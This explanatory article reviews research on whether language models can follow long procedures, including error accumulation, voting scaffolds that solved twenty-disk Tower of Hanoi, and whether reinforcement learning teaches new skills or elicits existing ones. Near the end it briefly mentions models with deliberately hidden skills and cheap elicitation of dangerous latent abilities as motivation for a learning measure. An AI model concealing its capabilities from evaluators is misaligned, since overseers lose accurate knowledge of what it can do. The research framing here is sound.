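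The result most relevant to the popular saying came when Shojaee and colleagues added pseudocode for the standard solution to the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The same thing happened with Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble following logical steps, even when they don't have to work out a solution.

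That conclusion is a little too broad, because they tried only one algorithm for each puzzle. Their method for the Tower of Hanoi was recursive: to move ten disks, move nine, then one, then nine again. This requires keeping track of many unfinished subtasks, whereas the rule about the smallest disk requires only the current position and the last move. The pseudocode for Checker Jumping described a trial-and-error search, which can take far more steps than the solution itself. Putting a correct method in the prompt was clearly not enough, though a better-written procedure might have helped more.

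### Which objections hold up

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came out the same month and argued that the design of the tests caused the collapse. Claude Opus did most of the writing, and Lawsen ran the experiments. The reply makes four main objections, some stronger than others.

One objection concerns the limit on output. Each move takes about ten tokens to write, so the 8,191 moves for thirteen disks need about 82,000 tokens, more than the models were allowed. Failures at that size were therefore not evidence about the models' reasoning, and Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped all sizes above twelve. But the models were already failing at eight disks, where the final list of moves needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit.

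The objection about the river-crossing puzzle is correct. In this puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the original test counted these cases as failures. The revised paper covers only up to five pairs. However, the models already did badly with three pairs, where a solution takes just 11 moves, so the unsolvable cases don't explain all of their failures.

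Lawsen also suggests that the models chose not to write out every move. In a replication posted on Twitter, one model described the pattern and added "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This probably explains some failures on long puzzles, but it doesn't explain the many wrong moves that the simulator found well before the end of the list.

In support of the last objection, Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials to measure the success rate precisely. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and that using tools would defeat the purpose of the test. The programs show that the models could state a correct method, but the computer, not the model, would carry out the 32,767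 moves.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes planning, which is deciding what steps to take, from execution, which is carrying them out. The models Apple tested often made dozens of correct moves before their first mistake, which suggests that they had the right plan but failed to execute it. If so, the Tower of Hanoi results are good evidence that these models couldn't reliably follow a long procedure, but weak evidence that models can't reason.

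### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, whatever happened before, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of getting t moves right in a row is then p^t. The table applies this formula to the puzzle.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move | 99.99% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
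| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A model that is right 99.9 percent of the time would score very well on most tests, but it would solve the ten-disk puzzle only about one time in three. To have an even chance of solving the twenty-disk puzzle, it could make only about one error in 1.5 million moves.

The 99 percent column also shows that a steady error rate can look like a sudden collapse. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so success falls from 73 percent with five disks to 8 percent with eight, even though the error rate per move stays the same. A reader can't tell this from a real breakdown in reasoning by looking at a graph of accuracy against the number of disks. The position of the first mistake is more informative. Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before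 move 50 with twelve, which is hard to explain with a constant error rate.

Turning the formula around gives the number of steps a model can complete with a chosen probability s of making no mistakes:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For even odds of success, H is 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9 percent and 6,931 at 99.99 percent. Sinha and colleagues point out that an improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent would look tiny on a test of short questions but makes the model useful for tasks ten times as long.

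Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, drew a much gloomier conclusion from similar arithmetic. In a debate at New York University in March 2023, he showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive models write one token at a time. If each token has some chance of going wrong, and no later token can fix the mistake, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer.

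This argument from mechanics assumes that models never correct themselves, which Apple's own data contradict. On puzzles of medium difficulty, Claude's chain of thought typically contained wrong solutions before a correct one, so a wrong token in the reasoning doesn't have to make the final answer wrong.

With self-correction, the chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of moves, but it can fall much more slowly. If a model makes a mistake on 1 percent of moves but repairs 99 out of every 100 mistakes in time, only one move in 10,000 leaves a lasting error. It would then solve the ten-disk puzzle about 90 percent of the time instead of almost never. The same argument applies to anything that sometimes makes mistakes, including a person copying figures by hand. The outcome depends on how often lasting errors happen, which has to be measured.

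### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that requires no planning. Their prompt contained everything the model needed, including a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

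They first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with between 4 and 32 billion weights and had them answer without written reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of still being right after 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5 percent per turn to explain this, which is far higher than its error rate on the first turn, so the models were getting worse as they went along.

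The model may have lost accuracy because a long text is harder to process or because earlier mistakes cause later ones. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's previous answers. When every earlier answer was correct, any loss of accuracy at turn 100 had to come from the length. They then increased the number of wrong answers while keeping the length the same.

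Both explanations were right. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start even with a flawless record, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in it rose. Very large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct record, so length alone hardly affected them. They still got worse when the record contained mistakes.

One would expect this from a system trained to predict text, since a transcript full of wrong sums is more likely to continue with another wrong sum. The experiment is convincing because Sinha and colleagues changed the mistakes directly. If they had only observed that the model made more mistakes late in a task, the reason might have been that the later steps were harder.

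Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, found a similar decline on a different task. They gave models a table of rules such as "from cat, on action red, go to desk" and had them track the current state over many turns. The smaller models' accuracy fell over time, even when an answer only had to follow from the model's previous one to count as correct. This is weaker evidence than the rewritten transcripts, because Samiei and colleagues did not control the mistakes.

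Samiei and colleagues also found that the form of the procedure matters. They compared two tables of 80 rules, one with 40 states and 2 possible actions in each, the other with 2 states and 40 possible actions in each. After 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash was still always right with the first table but right only about half the time with the second. They suspect that it had trouble picking the right rule from 40 very similar ones. A long procedure written for a model might therefore work better with many simple choices than with a few complicated ones.

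Written reasoning made a large difference in Sinha's experiment. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to succeed at tasks rather than continue text. It may also be because the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models worked out each turn afresh. Their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers.

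Sinha and colleagues did not get the same effect by prompting models to check their previous total before going on. This made the Gemma models more accurate in early turns, but the checking filled up the context window and made their accuracy fall more sharply later. The Qwen reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Deleting old turns from the text worked better because it removed mistakes that the model would otherwise have continued. This suits a running total, where only the latest value matters, but not a task that depends on details from much earlier.

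Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. When they had to answer at once, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than about six numbers reliably. Sinha and colleagues then measured the longest list that each reasoning model could add up with at least 80 percent accuracy:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

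If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one lasting error in 10,000 steps, and Gemini's to about one in 540. These rates don't apply directly to the Tower of Hanoi, because a model can add numbers in any order and in groups, whereas each move in the puzzle depends on the one before.

### Twenty disks without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin reported a system that made all 1,048,575 moves for twenty disks correctly. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without a reasoning mode, and asked it for only one move at a time.

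Each prompt contained the rule about the smallest disk, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, and software copied these into a new prompt. No prompt included the long history of earlier moves, so it couldn't confuse the model. Tests of several models showed that the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, so splitting up the task made the assumption of a constant error rate roughly true.

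A model with a constant error rate will still fail somewhere in a million moves unless that rate is extremely low. GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one mistake in a thousand moves, so a single chain of calls would almost certainly have failed within the first ten thousand. Meyerson and colleagues therefore had the model answer each step several times and accepted an answer only once it was three votes ahead of every other.

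If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong votes go to the same alternative, the chance that the right answer wins by k votes is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so all the moves will be right in about 99.9 percent of runs. If the model were right only 99 percent of the time, a lead of three would succeed in about a third of runs, but a lead of four would raise that to about 99 percent. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step.

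The formula assumes that the votes are independent. Meyerson and colleagues brought them closer to independence by discarding any reply that was too long or in the wrong format. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, often because the model had misread the position and then reasoned in circles. Repairing the format of such replies would have kept their mistakes in the vote. Discarding them greatly reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

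The run nearly failed at step 10,241, where the correct answer needed 18 votes to win because the model kept misreading which disk was on top of the third peg. In sample replies for two rival answers, it mistook disk 14, at the bottom of that peg, for the top disk and tried to put disk 13 on it. Both replies chose the same illegal move but recorded different positions afterwards, so the software counted them as different answers. If they had matched, the vote would have been closer.

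Meyerson and colleagues report one complete run, which is less informative than a success rate over many runs. But the number of undecided steps fell from round to round about as quickly as the theory predicted, which is good reason to believe the run wasn't just lucky.

### Model, prompt or scaffold?

A system made of GPT-4.1 mini, a prompt and a scaffold solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks. It would be misleading to say that the model can do this if given the right prompt, because the full list of moves would take about ten million tokens, far more than the model can write in one reply. One way to see what each part of the system contributed is to imagine removing it.

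The run would almost certainly fail without the votes. Without the software that passes on the position, the model would have to keep its own record, and its earlier mistakes would carry forward. The system might still do fairly well without the rule in the prompt, since Meyerson and colleagues chose the strategy that models most often suggested on their own. A few lines of ordinary code in place of the model would also solve the puzzle, faster and at almost no cost.

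Meyerson and colleagues are open about this. They treat the puzzle as a test of whether unreliable components can make up a reliable system, as they do in digital communication. They can, if someone can split the task into steps that the model usually gets right. For the Tower of Hanoi, people did this in advance. In a smaller experiment, the model itself split up multiplication problems and voted on how to split them. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers in the test and about 95 percent of the six-digit pairs. This is in one way more impressive, because the model supplied part of the plan. But multiplication also has a well-known method, and we don't yet know how well the approach works when nobody knows what the steps should be.

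Voting also gave Sinha and colleagues only small gains, even though it was decisive here. This is probably because each vote in their experiment came after the same long transcript, including any mistakes in it, so the votes were likely to go wrong together. A scaffold that adds more attempts may help a lot with such a task if it also gives each attempt a clean start, but may do little otherwise.

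### When most of the votes are wrong

Voting helps only if the model is right more often than it is wrong. If it gets a step right 40 percent of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its chance of getting the step right to 23 percent. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found this problem in Checker Jumping, even when the prompt explains the best strategy.

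With n checkers on each side, the puzzle takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so 12 checkers on each side take only 168 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini got most of these steps right almost every time but got a few wrong more than half the time. Most of its mistakes were in writing down the new position, not in choosing the move. When a red checker joined a long row of other red checkers, the model tended to leave one out. GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, tended to add an extra blue one.

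Transformers are known to have trouble copying long runs of identical symbols, which fits this pattern. The Tower of Hanoi avoids the problem because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might make the steps easier, though they did not try it. If they are right, a small change of notation would help more than any number of votes, which would be a good example for people who believe in finding the right prompt.

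Their own solution was a better scaffold. It first asks the model for the next step several times and accepts the answer if all the replies agree. If they don't, it asks the model to write out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before. It discards any continuation that contradicts the moves already made, then takes a vote on the step in question. A model that often gets a step wrong when it comes first may get it right when it comes later in a sequence.

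This method raised o4-mini's success rate from 76 percent with ordinary voting to 100 percent on puzzles with eleven checkers a side, and from 16 to 56 percent on those with twelve. GPT-5.2, at a low reasoning setting, solved 80 percent of puzzles with seventeen a side, which take 323 moves. With thirteen checkers a side, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution (about 36,000 per move), compared with 1.5 million per solution for ordinary voting.

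The advice to split a task into the smallest possible steps also did not always hold for GPT-5.2. On the larger puzzles, it did better when it could make any number of moves before starting again from the latest position than when it made one move per call. Pushkin and Abbé explain that once it had made a correct move, it tended to keep making correct ones. Earlier text can therefore help or harm a model, depending on whether that text is correct.

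Unlike these scaffolds, the one in *PRIME* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) can take back a move after accepting it. One agent carries out the steps, another checks them against the rules, and a third decides when to go back and try something else. On 86 kinds of task, including sorting and simulating Turing machines, average accuracy rose from 26.8 to 93.8 percent. Not all of this gain came from the scaffold, because Xu and colleagues also trained the agents with reinforcement learning. But when they removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that repeated checking mattered most.

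In the same study, a better prompt alone greatly improved performance on the puzzle of placing queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. A structured prompt that spelled out the constraints raised accuracy from 37.4 to 90.0 percent across seven open models, on boards of up to 12 by 12. The smallest model, with 8 billion weights, gained far more in relative terms than the largest. The puzzle has only as many queens as the board has rows, so accumulated errors are much less likely to undo the benefit of a good prompt than in a task with thousands of steps.

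Newer models have replaced all the ones in these experiments, so the exact puzzle sizes at which they failed are out of date, but the way they failed is likely to matter for longer. A model with a lower error rate can complete more steps, but it can still fail because of a few steps it consistently gets wrong, and these barely lower its average accuracy.

### Training a model to follow procedures

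Apple put pseudocode in the prompt, which left the models' weights unchanged. In *The Imitation Game*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the weights instead. They wrote programs for 18 tasks, recorded every step of the programs' execution as text, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on these records.

The records imitated a Turing machine in three ways. They showed loops written out in full as one long sequence of steps, kept each step as small as possible, and repeated the values a step needed just before that step. The repetition matters because a transformer can't overwrite old text as a Turing machine overwrites its tape, so the values it needs get further away as the text grows.

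Hua and colleagues trained the model on short problems and tested it on longer ones. When adding large numbers, it was right 97 percent of the time at the lengths it had trained on and 86.5 percent at the longest lengths. On a recursive task, training raised its accuracy on the longest problems from 3 percent to 87 percent. Without the small steps, it reached only 32 percent. So the model had learned something that carried over to longer problems, but it still made far too many mistakes for a task like the twenty-disk puzzle.

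After this training, the model writes out the steps itself, so a user no longer has to put the method in the prompt. Hua and colleagues supplied the procedures through worked examples, so it is fairly clear that the new skill came from those examples. The source of a new skill is much harder to identify when developers train a model only by rewarding correct answers.

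## Reinforcement learning: new skills, or skills the base model already had?

In the kind of reinforcement learning behind reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, a model attempts each training problem several times, software checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model writes every attempt itself, and the reward shows only that an attempt worked, not how to solve the problem. The successful methods may therefore have been in the base model all along, and a good enough prompt might have brought them out without any training. Researchers have argued about this since 2025.

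### What the rewards do

A common training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem. An attempt earns a reward r of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the attempt more or less likely depending on its advantage,

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If one of eight attempts is right, its advantage is about 2.65, and each of the other seven has an advantage of about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, they all have an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

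Training can therefore strengthen a rare method only if the model uses it during training. A method the model uses in one attempt in a thousand will appear in only about 1.6 percent of groups of 16 attempts.

### Solved at least once in k attempts

To find out what a base model can already do, researchers let it try each problem many times and calculate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. The standard way to estimate it is to make n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

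pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of these groups that contain only wrong answers. If 2 of 10 attempts are right, for example, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only wrong answers, so pass@3 is about 53 percent. Researchers then average the result over all the problems in a benchmark.

A high pass@k can be misleading. A model that solves a problem on 1 percent of its attempts has a pass@100 of 63 percent. Random guessing would also reach 63 percent at k = 1,000 on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a popular benchmark in this debate, because each question has only 1,000 possible answers. With enough attempts, even UNIFORM, the imaginary model that draws every token at random, would solve every problem.

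### When base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The mathematics tests mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 8B, on six benchmarks ranging from school word problems to the AIME. Other tests covered programming and mathematics problems with pictures.

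The trained models did much better on the first attempt. But as k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models usually overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

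Training can raise a model's average success rate and still leave it able to solve fewer problems. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 30 to 90 percent and lowers it on another from 2 percent to zero. The average rises from 16 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

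Yue and colleagues saw this happen gradually as they trained Qwen2.5-7B on a set of competition problems:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Training problems, pass@256 (%) | New problems, pass@1 (%) | New problems, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

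The crossover doesn't always happen, though. When they trained the same model with six different algorithms, all six versions still scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The trained versions scored between 96.4 and 97.4 percent, compared with 96.2 for the base model.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the models' solutions to the hardest GSM8K school math problems they had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them, at least one of its solutions was properly reasoned. Programming showed the same pattern as mathematics, and a program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by chance.

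They conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. Part of their evidence is that a base model assigned high probabilities to solutions written by its trained version, but they checked this on only two problems. The pass@k results are more convincing. They show that reinforcement learning, as people practised it in early 2025, mostly made models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve.

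Some kinds of training can take a model past this limit. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions did better than its base model at every k. Those solutions contained methods that the smaller model might never have found by itself.

### Better answers from the same weights

Pass@k requires a checker that can recognise the right answer. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) got much of the benefit of reinforcement learning without a checker or any training, by changing only how they sampled from the model.

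Their method favours complete answers with a high probability under the model. It is designed to draw each answer x in proportion to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the model's probability for x and α is usually 4. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up, calls α the sharpening exponent. Setting it to 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

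Lowering the temperature has a different effect because it works on one token at a time. Suppose a solution can start in two ways. One opening has a probability of 40 percent and always leads to the same solution. The other has a probability of 60 percent and leads to three different solutions, each with an overall probability of 20 percent. With α = 2, Karan and Du's method squares the probabilities of whole solutions, so the probability of the most likely one rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 3 × 0.04), or 57 percent. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities of the openings instead, so the probability of the same solution falls to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or 31 percent.

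Software can't list every possible answer, so it approximates these shares. It has the model write 192 tokens, picks a random point in the answer so far, and has the model rewrite everything from there. It uses the probabilities of the two versions to decide which to keep. After ten rewrites, it moves on to the next 192 tokens. This takes almost nine times as many tokens as writing the answer once.

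The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH500 and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with one final answer to each.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Karan and Du's method | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
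| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |

Low temperature alone accounts for most of the improvement. The comparison on programming also favours the sampling method a little, because the reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems. Karan and Du report an even larger lead on HumanEval with a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, but reinforcement learning had lowered that model's score from 21.3 to 13.4 percent, so the trained model was a weak baseline.

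These results are stronger evidence of an existing skill than a high pass@k, because nobody has to recognise the right answer. They also show that a poor sampling rule can hide a skill just as a poor prompt can. The set-up matters a lot. With the same Qwen2.5-7B weights, Yue and colleagues measured 34.5 percent on MATH500, while Karan and Du measured 49.8 percent. However, the method can help only if correct answers already tend to be more likely than wrong ones, so it can't recover a solution that is very improbable under the model.

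### Does longer training reach further?

Yue and colleagues may have looked at models whose training ended too early. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers on the ProRL project trained a small model for much longer and reported that it learned to solve tasks the starting model had never solved.

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained such a model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions. The starting model had 1.5 billion weights and had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it was not strictly a base model. Its average score rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on puzzles came from learning the answer format, because the starting model had kept putting its answers in a box instead of between the required tags.

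Higher scores on the first attempt don't show whether the starting model could have solved the same problems with more attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Invisible Leash?* on two ProRL models, with up to 16,384 attempts at each problem. They corrected many formatting errors so that the errors wouldn't count as failures. Four of them had also worked on ProRL.

The second ProRL model solved 48 problems that the starting model never solved in the same number of attempts. It failed on 175 that the starting model solved, and both models solved 2,388. So ProRL's claim to have solved new problems is correct, but the model lost more than three times as many problems as it gained.

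The puzzles show how much the answer depends on the task. On a hard version of graph colouring, in which connected points must have different colours, the first ProRL model solved 96 percent of the puzzles on the first attempt and the starting model solved 12 percent. With 2,048 attempts, both solved them all. On another version, with 20 points, the trained model stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model solved 28 percent on the first attempt and the starting model 4 percent, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40 percent and the trained model 30 percent.

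"Never solved" can only mean "not solved in the attempts made". If a model fails 16,384 times in a row, we can be 95 percent confident that its success rate is below about 0.02 percent, but not that it is zero.

Lucky guesses also become a problem again when models get very large numbers of attempts. Random guessing would solve nearly all of the 2024 AIME problems in 8,192 attempts. With that many attempts, the starting model solved 93.3 percent of them and the first ProRL model only 83.3 percent. Wu and colleagues also found that the trained model's final answers were less varied, which would make lucky guesses rarer. The lower score is therefore weak evidence that training destroyed any reasoning ability. The results on puzzles and programming are more informative.

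Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that training can first narrow the range of problems a model can solve and later widen it. In their mathematical analysis, the expected change in a token's score is proportional to the probability that the model picks it. Early in training, a common method that works fairly well therefore gains probability quickly, while the probability of a better but rare method hardly changes. Once the model almost always uses the common method, that method's probability can barely rise further. If the model then tries the rare method and gets a higher reward, training can shift probability towards it.

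Wu and colleagues' results don't yet support this pattern. Their study followed another small model through 300 training steps and compared it with its starting version on a set of olympiad problems. The number of newly solved problems fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number the model could no longer solve rose from 22 to 61. On two other benchmarks, gains briefly outnumbered losses, but not at the end of training. The second stage may take more than 300 steps to reach.

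### New combinations of old skills

A model may have two skills without being able to use one after the other. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with functions that change strings of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g repeats its last letter, applying f and then g turns abc into cbaa.

They first taught a model the individual functions, then rewarded it for solving problems that combined two of them. The model learned to handle combinations it had not seen in training, including chains of more than two functions. Training it to predict the next token on the same data didn't have this effect. The new ability also carried over to a different kind of task, if the model already knew the individual skills for it.

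The training problems had to require combining skills. When Yuan and colleagues rewarded the model only for using single functions, it got better at those but still could not combine them. They argue that many pass@k comparisons miss this kind of learning because the base model already does well on the chosen tasks if it gets enough attempts.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found something similar with Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Trained models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on and use arrangements of operations they had not seen before. They learned balanced calculations such as (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) before more deeply nested ones such as 3 + (5 × (7 − 2)), which they continued to have trouble with.

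Researchers can rule out that a model had already seen a strategy by controlling everything it learns from. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a 2026 conference paper, does this with a transformer trained on artificial rules for rewriting symbols. After training with rewards for correct final answers, the transformer solved new problems that it had rarely solved before that training, even when it was given far more attempts.

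In *OMEGA* (2025), however, models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69 percent on each, but mostly failed problems that required combining two of them. This fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that practising single skills isn't enough to learn to combine them.

*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with their work. It used chains of small algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. Models that had first been trained on worked examples of two-part chains learned to solve chains of three to five parts through reinforcement learning. Models that could do the individual steps but had seen no such examples did not improve. This may be because they almost never solved a whole chain, so training had few or no successes to reward.

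For ordinary mathematics, *Composition-RL* (2026) reports large gains from training on pairs of problems in which the second requires the answer to the first. On tests with three linked problems, a model with 4 billion weights scored 69.4 percent after this training, compared with 40.3 percent after training on separate problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but that practicing those skills separately may not be enough for the combined tasks.

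As of late 2026, good evidence supports both sides' main findings. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's existing successes more reliable, sometimes while making rarer ones less likely. It can also teach new combinations of skills when training rewards them and the model gets some of them right. Most of the evidence comes from small models, often on artificial tasks. It doesn't show whether the base version of the OpenAI model that solved the unit distance problem could have found the same proof through repeated sampling.

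### How many bits did the model learn?

Test scores alone can't show whether training taught a model a new skill or brought out one it already had, because the score may start low and end high in both cases. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much information a model takes in during fine-tuning. The distinction matters for safety because people with little data or computing power may be able to bring out a dangerous skill that a model already has.

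Their measure is based on how unexpected each correct answer is. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p, its loss is log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit at 50 percent and 0 at 100 percent. Software records the loss on each training example just before the model learns from it. The excess description length, or EDL, is

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and L is the fully trained model's average loss on new examples.

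Donoway and colleagues explain the measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers. She can send Bob an answer using only as many bits as the model's loss on it, because Bob gets the rest from his copy's prediction. Both then train their copies on that answer in the same way, so the copies stay identical. The EDL is the part of her message that the model has learned and can use on new examples.

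An example shows the difference between bringing out a skill and teaching one. Two models have to answer A or B, and both go from 50 percent accuracy to 100 percent.

One model can already recognise prime numbers but does not know which letter stands for "prime". In the ideal case, it learns this from the first example. That example takes 1 bit to encode and all later ones take none, so the EDL is 1 bit.

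The other model has to learn a letter for each of 1,000 invented words, and someone chose each letter by tossing a coin. Knowing the letter for one word does not help with the next, so the loss is 1 bit when each word first appears. Once the model has learned them all, the EDL is 1,000 bits. If someone tossed the coin again every time a word appeared, there would be nothing to learn, so the loss would stay at 1 bit and the EDL would be zero.

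In practice, a model may need many examples just to learn which letter to use. The EDL therefore depends on the training method as well as on what the model already knew, and no obvious number of bits separates bringing out a skill from teaching one. The definition also requires examples with known answers, so it does not directly settle the dispute about training with rewards. Models with deliberately hidden skills are a useful test for such a measure, because the experimenters know the skill is there.

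Donoway and colleagues also divide the EDL by the number of trainable weights to measure how much information each one has to hold. They write that, in experiments, the two kinds of learning show clearly different patterns as training scales up. If a skill is already present, changing a small part of the network may be enough to bring it out.

### An edit to 0.016 percent of the weights

In 2026 Takehi and colleagues reported an extreme case of such a change. According to Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directly edited 131,072 of the roughly 0.8 billion weights (0.016 percent) in a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, without ordinary training. The small model's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent, and it also got better at following instructions.

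The small model may well have already known the mathematics, but the percentage alone doesn't prove it. If each weight takes 16 bits, the edited weights can hold about 2 million bits, or roughly 260,000 characters of plain text. That is far more than the answers to 500 problems would take up.

The improvement in following instructions suggests that the edit had a more general effect, such as helping the model finish its solutions or present its answers properly. One could test this by giving the original model better prompts, lower temperatures and more attempts. If it then came close to 48 percent, the edit probably added little mathematical skill. Testing both models on new problems would show whether the improvement extends beyond the benchmark.

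Ahmed did not test the editing but points out that an edit can work even if the editor found it by searching rather than by understanding the network. In Ahmed's own experiments on reading weights, Claude Opus 5.5 often relied on its familiarity with public datasets. For instance, it mistook a network trained on satellite images for one trained on photographs of animals.

### What "it was in the base model all along" can mean

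Saying that the base model already had a skill may mean only that it gave the right answer some probability, which is true even of UNIFORM and is not evidence of skill. The claim is more informative if it means that the model finds the answer within a few hundred attempts, far more often than guessing would, as the base models tested by Yue and colleagues did on many problems. Karan and Du's results support a stronger claim, that many right answers were already among the base model's most likely answers.

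In the experiments on combining skills, the model had the individual skills but could rarely or never put them together. It could be said to have had the combined skill all along only in the sense that anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic already knows every theorem that follows from them.

None of this shows that a prompt could have replaced the training. If a base model solves a problem on 1 percent of its attempts, a user who runs it 100 times gets about one right answer and has to find it among the 99 wrong ones. Choosing the most common answer won't help if some wrong answer appears more often than the right one. With a prompt that works, the user can rely on the first answer.

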